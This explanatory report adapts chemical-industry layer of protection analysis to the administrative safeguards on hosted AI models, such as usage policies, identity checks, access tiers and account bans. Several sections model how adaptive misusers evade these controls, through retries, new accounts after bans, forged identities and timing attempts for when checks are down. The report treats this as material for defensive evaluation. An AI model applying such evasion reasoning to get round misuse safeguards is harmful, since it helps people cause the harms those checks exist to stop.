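# How much risk reduction to credit to AI access controls, identity checks and usage policies

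## How protection-layer accounting works, and the AI measures it is asked to count

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method from the chemical industry for estimating how often a dangerous event at a plant will end in harm, given the safeguards in place. The analyst assigns each qualifying safeguard a probability of failing when needed, then multiplies these probabilities together. Safeguards that don't qualify are left out of the calculation, even if they are worth having. Companies developed the method for their own use in the 1990s, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), and the institute's Center for Chemical Process Safety set it out in a book in 2001.

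Companies that host frontier AI models face a similar accounting problem. A hosted model runs on computers that the provider controls, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. The provider can therefore set terms, check who is asking, give some customers more access than others and close accounts. Engineers would class all of these as administrative controls, meaning rules, procedures and permissions rather than engineered barriers. Advice to layer defences is common. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) favours several independent, overlapping layers for general-purpose AI, so that the others still work if one fails. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises people who recommend layers for not putting a value on them. LOPA is one strict way to do so.

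### One cause, one consequence

LOPA does not deal with a plant as a whole. The unit of analysis is a scenario, which pairs one cause with one consequence, and analysts take the pairs one at a time, as CEP's *LOPA*, a short introduction to the method, explains. The cause is the initiating event: the smallest combination of failures or errors that sets the sequence going. Its frequency is the number of times a year that it happens. Then come the independent protection layers (IPLs), safeguards that can each stop the scenario alone. Each has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), where 0.1 means one failure in ten demands. In its simplest form the calculation is:

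harm frequency = initiating-event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

The analyst compares the calculated frequency with a tolerable frequency, the highest rate at which the company or its regulator will accept a consequence of that severity. If the calculated frequency is higher than this limit, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

One real example is the fuel tank that overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005. Roughly 300 tonnes of petrol escaped before the vapour ignited and exploded. The UK's Process Safety Leadership Group later wrote guidance on using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for tank overflows, in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009).

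Suppose that the level control on such a tank fails once in ten years and the tank starts to overfill. An alarm should prompt an operator to stop the transfer, but the operator fails to do so one time in ten. An automatic shut-off with its own sensor and valve backs up the operator, and it fails one time in a hundred. The example is hypothetical, but each figure is a typical value from *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a training course by the consultancy Kenexis.

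| What goes wrong | Value | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| The level control fails and the tank starts to overfill | 0.1 a year | once in 10 years |
| The operator does not stop the transfer | 0.1 | once in 100 years |
| The automatic shut-off does not work | 0.01 | once in 10,000 years |

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 gives 0.0001 a year. Whether that is good enough depends on the target, which somebody has to choose and defend. The targets in Kenexis's course are 0.00001 a year for a scenario that kills one person and 0.000001 for one that kills several, so the tank misses by a factor of ten or a hundred. Under the Leadership Group's more lenient risk matrix, a scenario that could kill up to fifty people is tolerable between once in 10,000 years and once in 100,000, provided that the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The example is right at the once-in-10,000-years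 limit.

The method is deliberately coarse. Analysts typically work to the nearest power of ten, and Kenexis requires every layer to cut the risk at least tenfold. Under this rule, a safeguard that stops 80 per cent of dangerous events gets no credit as a layer, even though it would be useful.

### What a safeguard has to pass

In process safety, a safeguard must be independent, capable, maintained, validated and audited before it gets credit, which is the amount of risk reduction an analysis may attribute to it. Sources mostly agree on these requirements but group them differently. The Leadership Group lists three tests, AIChE lists seven, and *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) groups them under four headings.

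Independence comes first because an analyst may multiply two layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) only if the failure of one leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) states this assumption and argues that it does not hold for a plant's control and safety systems when the possible causes include a cyber attack.

It can also break down without an attacker. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a safety notice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a petrol overfill in a unit that captures vapour at fuel terminals. The overfill protection and the emergency shutdown both relied on the control system that regulated the normal flow. When that system failed, the valves stayed open and the overfill protection failed too. If both of the illustrative tank's layers depended on the failed controller in the same way, the harm frequency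 would rise from 0.0001 a year to 0.1, though the plant would still have two layers on paper.

Under the Leadership Group's guidance, a capable safeguard must by itself detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm alone is therefore not a protection layer, because it doesn't stop the flow of petrol. The alarm, the operator and a working valve may together count as one layer.

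A protection layer's capability depends partly on its speed. Bridges and colleagues usually want the operator's maximum response time to be at most half the time available before the accident. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems at CERN, points out that even a reliable and independent barrier is useless if it acts after the harm has become irreversible. For AI misuse, the relevant interval is the response window, which runs from the first detectable sign of misuse to the point at which stopping it no longer prevents the harm.

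A safeguard needs maintenance to keep working and validation to show that it works. Bridges and colleagues describe how three chemical companies validated their operators' responses to alarms. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response against the limit for that alarm. No operator failed in 98 drills covering twelve alarm responses. Each response was still assigned a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, the best that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) allows for a human.

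That caution is reasonable, because some of the alarms had only five drills each. Operators who failed 45 per cent of the time would still pass five drills in a row about one time in twenty, so the companies' confidence depends on pooling results across similar tasks. The drills also did not test whether an operator would notice the alarm. Organisations with only a written procedure and a training course have less evidence than this, and procedures and training earn little credit in process safety.

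An audit confirms that the tests take place and that the records support the claimed PFD, typically after one year and then every five years. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, analysts normally settle effectiveness and independence during the LOPA but frequently leave auditability until somebody has to carry out the audit, which may never happen.

*Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the consultancy Primatech, warns that the same safeguard may count as a protection layer in one scenario but not in another. In an example from the Leadership Group's guidance, the wall around a fuel tank can keep spilled petrol out of the groundwater but does nothing to prevent a vapour cloud.

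Access security is one of AIChE's seven attributes, and Primatech defines it as the administrative and physical means of keeping people from changing a safeguard without authority. On a chemical plant, controlling access is therefore a condition that a layer must meet. Treating it as a layer in its own right, as AI providers might want to, requires it to meet a higher standard.

### Where a number can go

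A measure can lower the risk without being a layer. According to Kenexis's course, layers act after the initiating event has occurred and do not prevent it. Suppose better maintenance makes the tank's level control fail once in twenty years instead of once in ten. This lowers the first number in the formula, the frequency of the initiating event, but the operator and the shut-off valve are no more reliable than before.

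AIChE describes conditional modifiers as probabilities that generally concern what happens after a release: whether the vapour ignites, whether people are nearby, and whether the exposure kills them. If an analyst puts the chance of ignition at 0.3, the tank's calculated frequency of fire drops to 0.00003 a year, even though nobody has added a safeguard. Some operators used 0.3 in their studies, but the Leadership Group traced the figure to offshore blowouts and warned that it did not directly apply to a spill like Buncefield. The group tentatively proposed a probability of 1 that ignition would lead to an explosion, which gives no reduction for that step.

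There are also enabling conditions, states that must hold for the initiating event to lead anywhere. A tank can overflow only during filling, for instance. Most scenarios have none. With everything included, the formula becomes:

harm frequency = the sum, over all initiating events, of (frequency × enabling conditions × PFDs × conditional modifiers)

Halving the event frequency at the start of the calculation gives the same product as adding a factor of 0.5 later, because all the factors multiply. The choice still matters, partly because the two claims need different evidence. To claim a lower frequency, an analyst has to know how many events would occur with and without the measure. To claim a PFD, the analyst has to know how often the safeguard fails in the events that do occur.

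The other reason is double counting. If the failure rate comes from plants that already had the better maintenance, it already includes the gain, and deducting for it again is an error. Some measures could count either as a change in frequency or as part of a layer. A cross-check before a transfer starts can make misrouted fuel rarer, while a check during filling can catch a stuck gauge. The Leadership Group allows analysts to treat cross-checks either way, depending on the circumstances. Its list of faults in early overfill studies includes double counting the benefit of human tasks and using overoptimistic figures for human error.

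### From sign-up to expulsion

For a hosted AI model the initiating event is a person setting out to misuse it. That person meets the same administrative measures as any honest customer, in roughly this order:

1. The usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model, and they accept it when they sign up.
2. Account registration ties their use to a login, typically with contact details and a means of payment.
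3. Identity verification checks that the applicant is the real person or organisation they claim to be, and a know-your-customer (KYC) check adds screening of who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for.
4. The access tier fixes which capabilities the account gets, and a trusted-access programme gives vetted users capabilities or relaxed safeguards that ordinary accounts do not get.
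5. Account termination, or a ban, closes the account after the provider has detected misuse.

This list excludes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and content classifiers, which scan the model's inputs and outputs, because they are separate technical safeguards.

Several of the five measures depend on the same account, so they should not be counted as five separate layers. A common component of this sort was also the problem in the vapour recovery unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes limits on access and authorisation in a layered safety architecture, ahead of monitoring and intervention. It also cautions that authorisation can become superficial, and that extra layers help only if they address the relevant failures and avoid unnecessary shared weaknesses.

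Usage policies and identity checks also enter the formula in different places. A would-be misuser who reads the policy and gives up has not started a scenario, so a policy that works this way lowers the initiating-event frequency. An identity check applies to someone who has already started, so it could in principle count as a layer. This depends on what the analyst chooses as the initiating event. If it were a harmful request from a live account, the same identity check would affect the frequency instead. A PFD may also vary by attacker class, meaning a group of misusers with similar skill, money and persistence, so a single figure for all classes could be badly wrong. It is still an open question which of the five measures can be given a number in the formula, and where that number would go.

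## Why process safety gives procedures and training little credit

In a chemical plant, the closest equivalents of a usage policy or an access rule are operating procedures and the training that goes with them. No plant could run safely without them, but layer of protection analysis (LOPA) gives them almost no credit as protection layers.

Process safety gives procedures and training little credit mainly because of their purpose. In *Are Your Credits Worthy?* (2012), Lay, Long and colleagues, who worked for the US workplace safety regulator, distinguish controls from safeguards. A control keeps a process within its normal range, while a safeguard interrupts the chain of events after the controls have failed. They count normal operating procedures and training as controls, so they insist that a hazard study should never list these as safeguards.

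Crediting procedures and training would also count them twice. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) gives a worked example in which operators are assumed to connect a fuel delivery to the wrong tank once in 200 attempts. With 50 deliveries a year, that is one error every four years. Operators with that error rate presumably already have a procedure and some training, so multiplying by a further 0.1 for "training" would cut the calculated risk tenfold without changing anything at the site.

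Better procedures, like better maintenance, can still make the initiating event rarer. Bridges and Clark estimate in *LOPA and Human Reliability* (2011) that people make three to five times as many errors without a checklist.

### When a human response earns credit

Emergency procedures are different, because operators use them after something has gone wrong. Lay and colleagues accept them as safeguards if the hazard study team verifies that the procedure matches actual practice, that operators can carry it out and have been trained in it, and that somebody keeps it up to date. In LOPA, the credit then goes to the operator's whole response to a particular alarm, with a PFD of 0.1 at best. If the estimate is worse than 0.1, the response gets no credit. According to Bridges and Clark, some companies give human layers no credit, partly because human error is hard to measure.

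To get the 0.1, an operator needs a clear trigger, usually an alarm at a fixed limit, and a written procedure for responding to it. Bridges and colleagues require a troubleshooting guide that covers what to do immediately, how to decide whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. They exclude any response in which the operator has to diagnose a new kind of fault.

Operators also need enough time to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. If they would only find the problem on their rounds, which they make every four hours, noticing it could take four hours. Deciding takes time too. Older research on nuclear control rooms suggested that operators would reach the right diagnosis 90 per cent of the time if they had ten minutes and 99 per cent if they had forty. The action itself may take longer than expected. Lay and colleagues describe a refinery that took credit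 for a valve to contain a leak, although an operator had to climb three 15-foot ladders and cross a hot pipe to close it.

The person whose error began the event can't be credited with catching it, because whatever caused the error, such as fatigue or a wrong instruction, may still be present. Bridges and Clark extend this to the person's whole work group, including the supervisor, because people who work together come to trust each other. Another group can be credited if it shares no staff with the first and has an incentive to find the first group's mistakes. Bridges and Clark normally allow an exception if enough time or distance separates the two actions, or if the alarm keeps repeating.

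Finally, the site has to show that the response works, preferably through drills, and audit the results. A site without drill data can estimate the PFD instead. Bridges and colleagues adapted a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for this purpose. It starts with 0.0008, the lowest error rate that they consider possible, and adjusts it for practice and for conditions such as stress, fatigue and the quality of the procedure. If an operator practises the response *n* times a year, counting both drills and real alarms, the adjustment for practice is:

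practice factor = (250 ÷ n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n ÷ 1000)²

For one drill a year the factor is about 27, which brings the estimate to 0.022. High stress doubles it to 0.044. With everything else at its normal value, the outcome then depends on the written procedure:

| Written procedure | Multiplier | Estimated PFD | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 95% accurate and well laid out | 1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Over 90% accurate but badly laid out | 3 | 0.13 | none |
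| Under 85% accurate | 8 | 0.35 | none |
| 75% accurate or less, or not at hand | 20 | 0.88 | none |

The paper treats the last row as normal for the process industry. Its multipliers come partly from internal data at the authors' consultancy, so the exact values deserve some scepticism, but the pattern is clear enough. A good procedure earns no credit by itself, and a bad one can eliminate the credit for the person following it. Practising monthly instead of yearly would reduce the estimate in the top row to about 0.01, but the credit would stay at 0.1.

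### What the alarm drills can support

The best direct evidence for a human layer in this literature comes from alarm drills at three chemical companies, in which no operator failed. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, depending on the alarm, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and no average exceeded half the time allowed.

Real emergencies are more stressful than drills, so Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the error rate a site observes in its drills, based on estimates from the nuclear regulator. For a PFD of 0.1 in a real event, operators should fail no more than one drill in twenty. The correction does not change the companies' own results, because their observed error rate was zero.

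Each drill took less than 15 minutes, and the companies thought that testing 5 to 10 per cent of the combinations of person and task might be enough where the tasks were similar. Even so, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) report in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms, although these companies usually recognise that they must test their equipment.

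A test also has to exercise the whole safeguard. Lay and colleagues describe a chlorine unloading station where operators tested the emergency shut-off every day by pressing the button, but nobody checked whether the valves closed. Corrosion had built up inside the valves, and a log of the daily tests would not have shown it. When a hose failed, the valves did not close and a large amount of chlorine escaped from the site.

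### Captive keys and bar codes

Where human error could be disastrous, Bridges and colleagues recommend equipment that prevents the error or compensates for it. One option is a captive key, which a worker needs to move a valve into a potentially unsafe position and can remove only when another valve is already in the right position. They give the captive key a PFD of 0.01.

Another option is a hand-held bar-code reader, which workers use to show that they have visited each device in the right order. Its PFD is between 1 and 0.1, so it may provide no risk reduction and normally gets no more credit than a human response. If a worker skips a step, the captive key stops the next valve from moving, whereas with the reader the scan is missing but the worker can carry on. The reader could get more credit if the plant's control computer, rather than the operator, checked the critical step.

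The stronger barrier isn't especially expensive. The paper lists a captive key at $500 to $1,000 and a bar-code system at $100 to $300. The swing elbow, a piece of pipe that can connect to only one line at a time, is at the top of its list, with a PFD of 0.001. These are typical values, which a site would still have to validate.

Even good hardware can depend on administrative controls. A captive key needs a strict ban on copying, and only one person at the site should have access to the machine that makes the keys. A dead-man valve closes when the worker lets go of the handle, but workers can tie the handle open. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is usually no better than 0.1.

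Field data exist for one such dependence. A relief valve opens to release excess pressure, and plants often have manual valves on either side of it. If somebody leaves one of those closed, the relief valve is useless. The standard precaution is to seal the manual valve and tag it as one that must stay open. Bridges and colleagues cite studies by several companies that found a PFD between 0.001 and 0.02 (0.1 to 2 per cent) for the relief valve itself. But the manual valves were closed about 1 to 4 per cent of the time, with the tags still in place.

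In response, a 2015 industry guideline set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1. A site can claim a lower PFD once independent audits show that staff leave the valves closed less than 0.5 per cent of the time, or once it installs a stronger measure such as a captive key. The 0.1 figure is harsh, since failure rates at other companies' plants were 1 to 4 per cent, well below 10 per cent. But a site that has not checked its own valves has no reason to assume that it does as well as those plants.

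### Overclaimed credit at fuel depots

Many companies have claimed credit on much weaker evidence. After the Buncefield explosion, operators of similar depots sent the Health and Safety Executive their LOPA studies of tank overfills. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) compiled data from 15 of these studies and reviewed seven in detail.

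One firm, anonymised as Company G, had multiplied its calculated risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together, the two factors cut the calculated risk tenfold, as much as a complete protection layer would. The reviewers considered both factors inappropriate and suggested removing them.

More of the problems involved human actions that could have earned credit with better evidence. Companies usually took the 0.1 for an operator's response from a table in a technical standard without showing that it applied to their site. At Company E, the same operator apparently responded to two alarms that the company had counted as separate layers, so the reviewers wanted one of them discounted. Company C gave its staff no credit for monitoring a transfer, because the same people had set it up, but it claimed 0.1 for their response to the alarms. It argued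 that an alarm gives people a second chance to notice their mistake.

Some studies made the initiating events look implausibly rare by multiplying small human-error figures together. Company A considered the possibility that a ship would arrive with too much ethanol. It received 14 deliveries a year. It multiplied that by 0.001 for excess fuel on the ship, 0.001 for an outside inspector's error and 0.1 for the tank operator's failure to catch the problem:

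14 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 a year

That is about once in 700,000 years. The reviewers doubted that the errors were independent and suspected that the operator's 0.1 appeared again later as a protection layer.

The individual error rates were also uncertain. For an operator's check of the free space in a tank, Company A used the standard's error rate of 0.001. Company B analysed a similar task under the conditions at its own site and arrived at 0.048. That is nearly fifty times higher, though the reviewers thought Company B might have been too cautious.

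Across all 15 studies, the total frequency of initiating events ranged from about once in 4,000 years to 12 times a year. Differences in the number of deliveries explain little of this range, because Company B, which had the highest total, had only about 14 times as many deliveries as Company A's ethanol tanks, which had the lowest. Estimates also vary widely outside fuel storage. In a European exercise that Lay and colleagues cite, seven well-qualified teams assessed the same hypothetical ammonia store, and their estimates typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. When estimates vary this much, it is easy to miss an unsupported 0.2 for training.

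Chambers and colleagues worked from the companies' paperwork and assumed it was accurate, so they acknowledge that some of their comments may be wrong. Overclaiming also did not always leave a depot with weak protection. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or better automatic system, typically one that would close the inlet valve without waiting for an operator.

### Where procedures are the only option

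*Use of Procedural Based Controls in Layer of Protection Analysis* (2008), a paper for an AIChE conference, criticizes the main LOPA textbook for giving procedures little credit even where few other safeguards exist. Procedures are often the only available way to control a hazard during start-ups, shutdowns and batch operations, in which a plant makes its product in separate lots. The paper proposes a checklist for deciding which procedures might qualify as independent layers.

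This complaint is reasonable, because giving every procedure zero credit can make a plant with excellent start-up procedures look no safer than a plant with poor ones. But a lack of alternatives shows only that the plant badly needs its procedures to work, not how often they fail. A checklist of good features doesn't show that either until somebody compares it with results.

Bridges and colleagues also reject the premise. In their view, it appears always possible to install protection layers against scenarios dominated by human error, and they list equipment for these cases. That may be optimistic for an old plant with a tight budget, but such a plant could still try to qualify for the ordinary human credit. For example, it could have someone from a different work group check the valves before a risky step, and test the checkers by deliberately setting some valves wrongly under safe conditions.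 If the checkers caught enough of these errors, the plant could argue for crediting the check with 0.1, but it would still have no case for crediting the written procedure that requires the check.

### What to ask about an AI access measure

The most basic question these requirements raise about any measure around a hosted AI model is whether it acts by itself. A usage policy can't stop anybody from sending a request, so it is much like a normal operating procedure. An identity check works like the captive key if the system withholds a capability until the customer has passed, though staff could weaken it by granting exceptions, just as copied keys would weaken the captive key. If the check only adds a name to a file, it is closer to the bar-code reader.

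A measure also has to act in time. When staff review flagged accounts, the response time includes any wait in the queue, just as a plant operator's response time includes the delay before the next inspection round reveals a problem.

To earn credit, a measure also has to work on the scenario being analyzed. An identity check that reliably catches false names won't stop a misuser who signs up under a real one. A reviewer deciding whether an unfamiliar series of biology questions is dangerous has to diagnose something new, and that kind of response earns no credit on a chemical plant. Reviews also need to be independent of earlier checks, so the employee who approved a customer's application would be a poor choice to judge that customer's account later.

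Testers would also have to run the complete review process, from the first sign of misuse to the moment the person loses access, and record how often it failed and how long it took. A written description of the process is not enough, nor is evidence that one part of it works. If the process depends on a human decision, ordinary LOPA would allow it a PFD of 0.1 at best, even with a perfect test record.

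## Failure probabilities when the threat is a person who adapts

A relief valve opens or sticks regardless of what anyone at the plant believes about it. If valves of one type have failed in one demand out of a hundred, an engineer can expect roughly the same rate next year, as long as the conditions and maintenance don't change. This stability makes a probability of failure on demand (PFD) worth measuring.

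A person who wants to misuse a hosted AI model can study an identity check, choose among several ways around it and try again after a refusal. Suppose the check fails in 1 per cent of attempts with one kind of deception and in 50 per cent with another. Testers who split their attempts evenly between the two would report a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.26, while testers who thought of only the first kind would report 0.01. For a misuser who knew which deception worked better, the PFD would be 0.5.

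An attacker's ability to choose when to try also matters. If a check works perfectly except for five days a year, when it is out of order, its PFD is about 0.014 for people who arrive at random, as equipment faults do. But someone who can tell when it is down and is willing to wait will get through every time.

### The objection from terrorism research

Security analysts had this argument long before anybody applied it to AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted risk methods that came from nuclear safety, including this formula:

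risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the damage. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) has much the same structure. It uses the frequency of the initiating event in place of threat, and the product of the layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) in place of vulnerability. Most objections to the threat-vulnerability-consequence model therefore also apply to LOPA when the initiating event is a person's decision.

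In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors, that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that its scores don't show how best to divide a defensive budget. He preferred two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that does best given that response.

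*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) includes an example in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns of the ranking. He avoids the top two because he expects defences there, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He carries out the third, so the two attacks the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero.

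Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. In another example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has 60 per cent. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from each plan to 200,000. Following a conventional analysis, the defender expects plan B and spends the whole budget on it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B will work, he will switch to plan A in the 40 per cent of cases where it won't. Defending only against plan B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while defending against both saves 576,000.

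More encouragingly, if the attacker in the same example can research both plans, there is a 28 per cent chance that he finds neither will work and does not attack. Brown and Cox point out that deterrence matters in security, though it has no place in the analysis of safety systems. It makes risk reduction harder for an AI provider to estimate, because a check with a reputation for strength may reduce the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. An analyst then can't estimate the frequency and the PFD separately.

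### What conditional estimates can still do

Ezell and colleagues, whose defence of the formula prompted the 2011 paper, saw no fundamental difference between conditioning a probability on what is known about a terrorist and on what is known about a machine. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take into account what the attacker knows and they don't.

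The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was less critical and called the framework philosophically suitable for breaking risk into parts. It described risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which is a weaker claim than that risk is their product.

Brown and Cox argue persuasively that nobody has a good way to predict which attack a group will choose next year. They cite research in which experts' probabilities for political and military events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Estimating the probability that an attempt succeeds, if someone makes it, requires less prediction. For example, testers can measure how often a novice with a week and a few hundred dollars manages to open an account in a false name, even if they can't predict how many novices will try.

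To be useful, such an estimate has to specify who is trying, what they know, which methods they may use and how many tries they get. If the provider doesn't know what the misuser has learned, Brown and Cox recommend listing the possibilities consistent with the evidence and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss across them is smallest. For the identity check with two weaknesses, a cautious analyst would therefore use 0.5 rather than the average.

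### Attacker classes

AI developers are often vague about whom they are defending against. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. The coding company Magic was unusually specific, describing a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Other developers refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining these terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe the attackers at all in their policies.

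Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Profiling every combination would be unmanageable in a LOPA, but four classes cover most of the range. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable definition of the novice class. The other three classes follow a five-tier scale that the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, devised for cyber operations.

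| Attacker class | Who belongs to it | RAND tier |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novices | One person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 | roughly 1 |
| Skilled individuals | One proficient person with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | 2 |
| Organised criminals | Crime syndicates | 3 |
| State-backed teams | Operations by the most capable state institutions | 4 and 5 |

The classes don't form a single ranking from least to most capable. The novice may have three times as much money as the skilled individual, and someone with a doctorate in virology may be very bad at getting round an account check. RAND also puts insiders in the third tier, but they need separate treatment when assessing access controls, because an employee of an approved customer already has the access that the identity check is meant to restrict.

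### Why one average is not enough

With classes defined, the LOPA calculation becomes a sum:

successful attempts a year = the sum, over all classes, of (attempts by that class × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ for that class)

As before, multiplying the PFDs is legitimate only if the layers don't share failures. The sum itself prevents another mistake, which is to measure one PFD for everybody. Here is an invented case with a single check:

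| Attacker class | Attempts a year | PFD | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novices | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Organised criminals | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Both together | 1,010 | 0.019 | 19 |

A provider that recorded only the totals would see a check that stops 98 per cent of attempts, which looks good enough for at least a tenfold credit. If only the organised group has the skill to cause the severe harm in the scenario, applying the pooled PFD to its ten attempts predicts about one success every five years. The group actually succeeds nine times a year, about 48 times as often.

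The pooled figure can also improve without any reduction in severe harm. If publicity brought in 10,000 novices instead of 1,000, the figure would fall from 0.019 to 0.011, even though the check was no better at stopping anyone. If the provider instead made the check ten times as effective against novices, total successes would drop from 19 to 10, but severe harm would not change.

Pooling can even point to the wrong weakness. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical record of two types of attack, carried out by elite and ordinary attackers:

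| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everybody | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works about twice as well as attack A for either group. Attack A's overall success rate, shown in the bottom row, is four times as high as B's only because the elite attackers mostly used A. A defender who saw only that row would spend the money on defending against A. If better defences against A drove people to B, the success rate of each group would roughly double.

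Brown and Cox say that a toy example like this one is enough to disprove a general claim. It doesn't show how often real data are misleading in this way. Its conditions are at least plausible for hosted AI models, because providers are likely to see many clumsy attempts and few skilled ones, and may not be able to tell them apart in their logs.

### Ten tries at the same check

A plant can also face the same demand repeatedly, but a failed pump doesn't try again because the shut-off valve worked. People do. If every try is independent, the chance of getting through at least once in *n* tries is:

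1 − (1 − PFD)ⁿ

A check with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 stops nine attempts out of ten. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times still has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ chance of getting through at least once, which is about 0.65, or two people out of three.

| PFD for one try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.65 | nearly 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

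If an attacker tries ten times, the check can fail no more than about once in a hundred tries for the overall PFD to stay at 0.1. The number of attempts also matters when evaluating AI capabilities. Zhang asks whether the chance of at least one success in five attempts or in a hundred better matches an attacker's time and money, and finds that developers' descriptions often lack the detail needed to answer.

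The tries may well not be independent. Suppose the check always fails for a tenth of the people, perhaps because they have unusually good forged papers, and never fails for the rest. The PFD is then 0.1 for both a single try and ten tries, since anyone the check stops once will be stopped every time. But a person who learns something from each refusal may have a better chance of getting through in ten tries than the 0.65 for independent tries. A test that gives every participant one try can't distinguish these cases, so testers need to follow the same people through repeated attempts.

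An analyst also has to define the initiating event consistently. If the event is a person setting out to misuse the model, the PFD must cover everything that person does, including retries. If each try is a separate event, the frequency has to go up tenfold instead. Combining a per-try PFD with a per-person frequency leaves out the retries and makes the risk look far too low.

### Counting time instead of failures

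How often someone retries depends on how much time and effort another attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues use this to avoid relying on a probability of failure on demand (PFD). They measure safeguards by the extra time a misuser needs, then ask how many misusers would be willing to spend that much time.

In one procedure, a hypothetical developer wants to show that novices cannot use its AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers then try to get the requests answered, with at least the resources and information that a novice would have. For each tester, the developer plots a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion. It then adds a time penalty for bans, estimated in a separate test, and combines the curves.

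The next step turns time into risk. A misuse attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts, *D* the expected damage from a success, and f(t) the distribution of the time that novices are willing to invest. Let p(t) be the chance of success after investing time *t*. This chance differs between a world without the assistant ("none"), one with an unprotected assistant ("pre") and one with the safeguards in place ("post"). The risks are then:

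R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

and the added risk, or uplift, is:

U = R(post) − R(none)

(The published equation for R(none) has p_pre inside the integral, but the definitions around it make clear that this is a slip.)

The remaining equation brings in the safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

*Q* is the number of harmful requests that a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant, so *r* requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the additional time needed to evade the safeguards for those *r* requests. It is a random variable because some people are luckier or more skilful than others. The equation means that safeguards delay what the novice eventually achieves but don't change it.

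A simplified example with invented numbers shows how adaptation affects access controls. A novice needs answers to 100 harmful requests, makes two requests a day, and has a 5 per cent chance of success after getting all the answers. Nobody succeeds with fewer answers or without the assistant. There are 40 attempts a year. Getting an account past the identity check takes three days. In one version of the example, the provider also bans each account after its fifth harmful request, so the novice needs 20 accounts.

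| Safeguards | Days needed | Novices willing to spend that long | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Identity check only | 53 | 19% | 0.38 |
| Identity check and bans | 110 | 5% | 0.10 |

The identity check makes little difference if the novice has to pass it only once. Combined with frequent bans, it takes up 60 days of the novice's time. Clymer and colleagues likewise say the purpose of know-your-customer (KYC) checks is to make it hard for a banned novice to open a new account. Together the two measures cut successes by three quarters, a PFD of 0.25, so they would still get no credit under LOPA.

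The result depends heavily on how many people are willing to spend the extra time. If 85 per cent of an organised group's attempts could continue for 50 days and 80 per cent could continue for 110, the same two measures would prevent only about 6 per cent of the group's successes. Clymer and colleagues confine their argument to novices, so a developer would need a separate case for every other type of attacker that could cause the harm.

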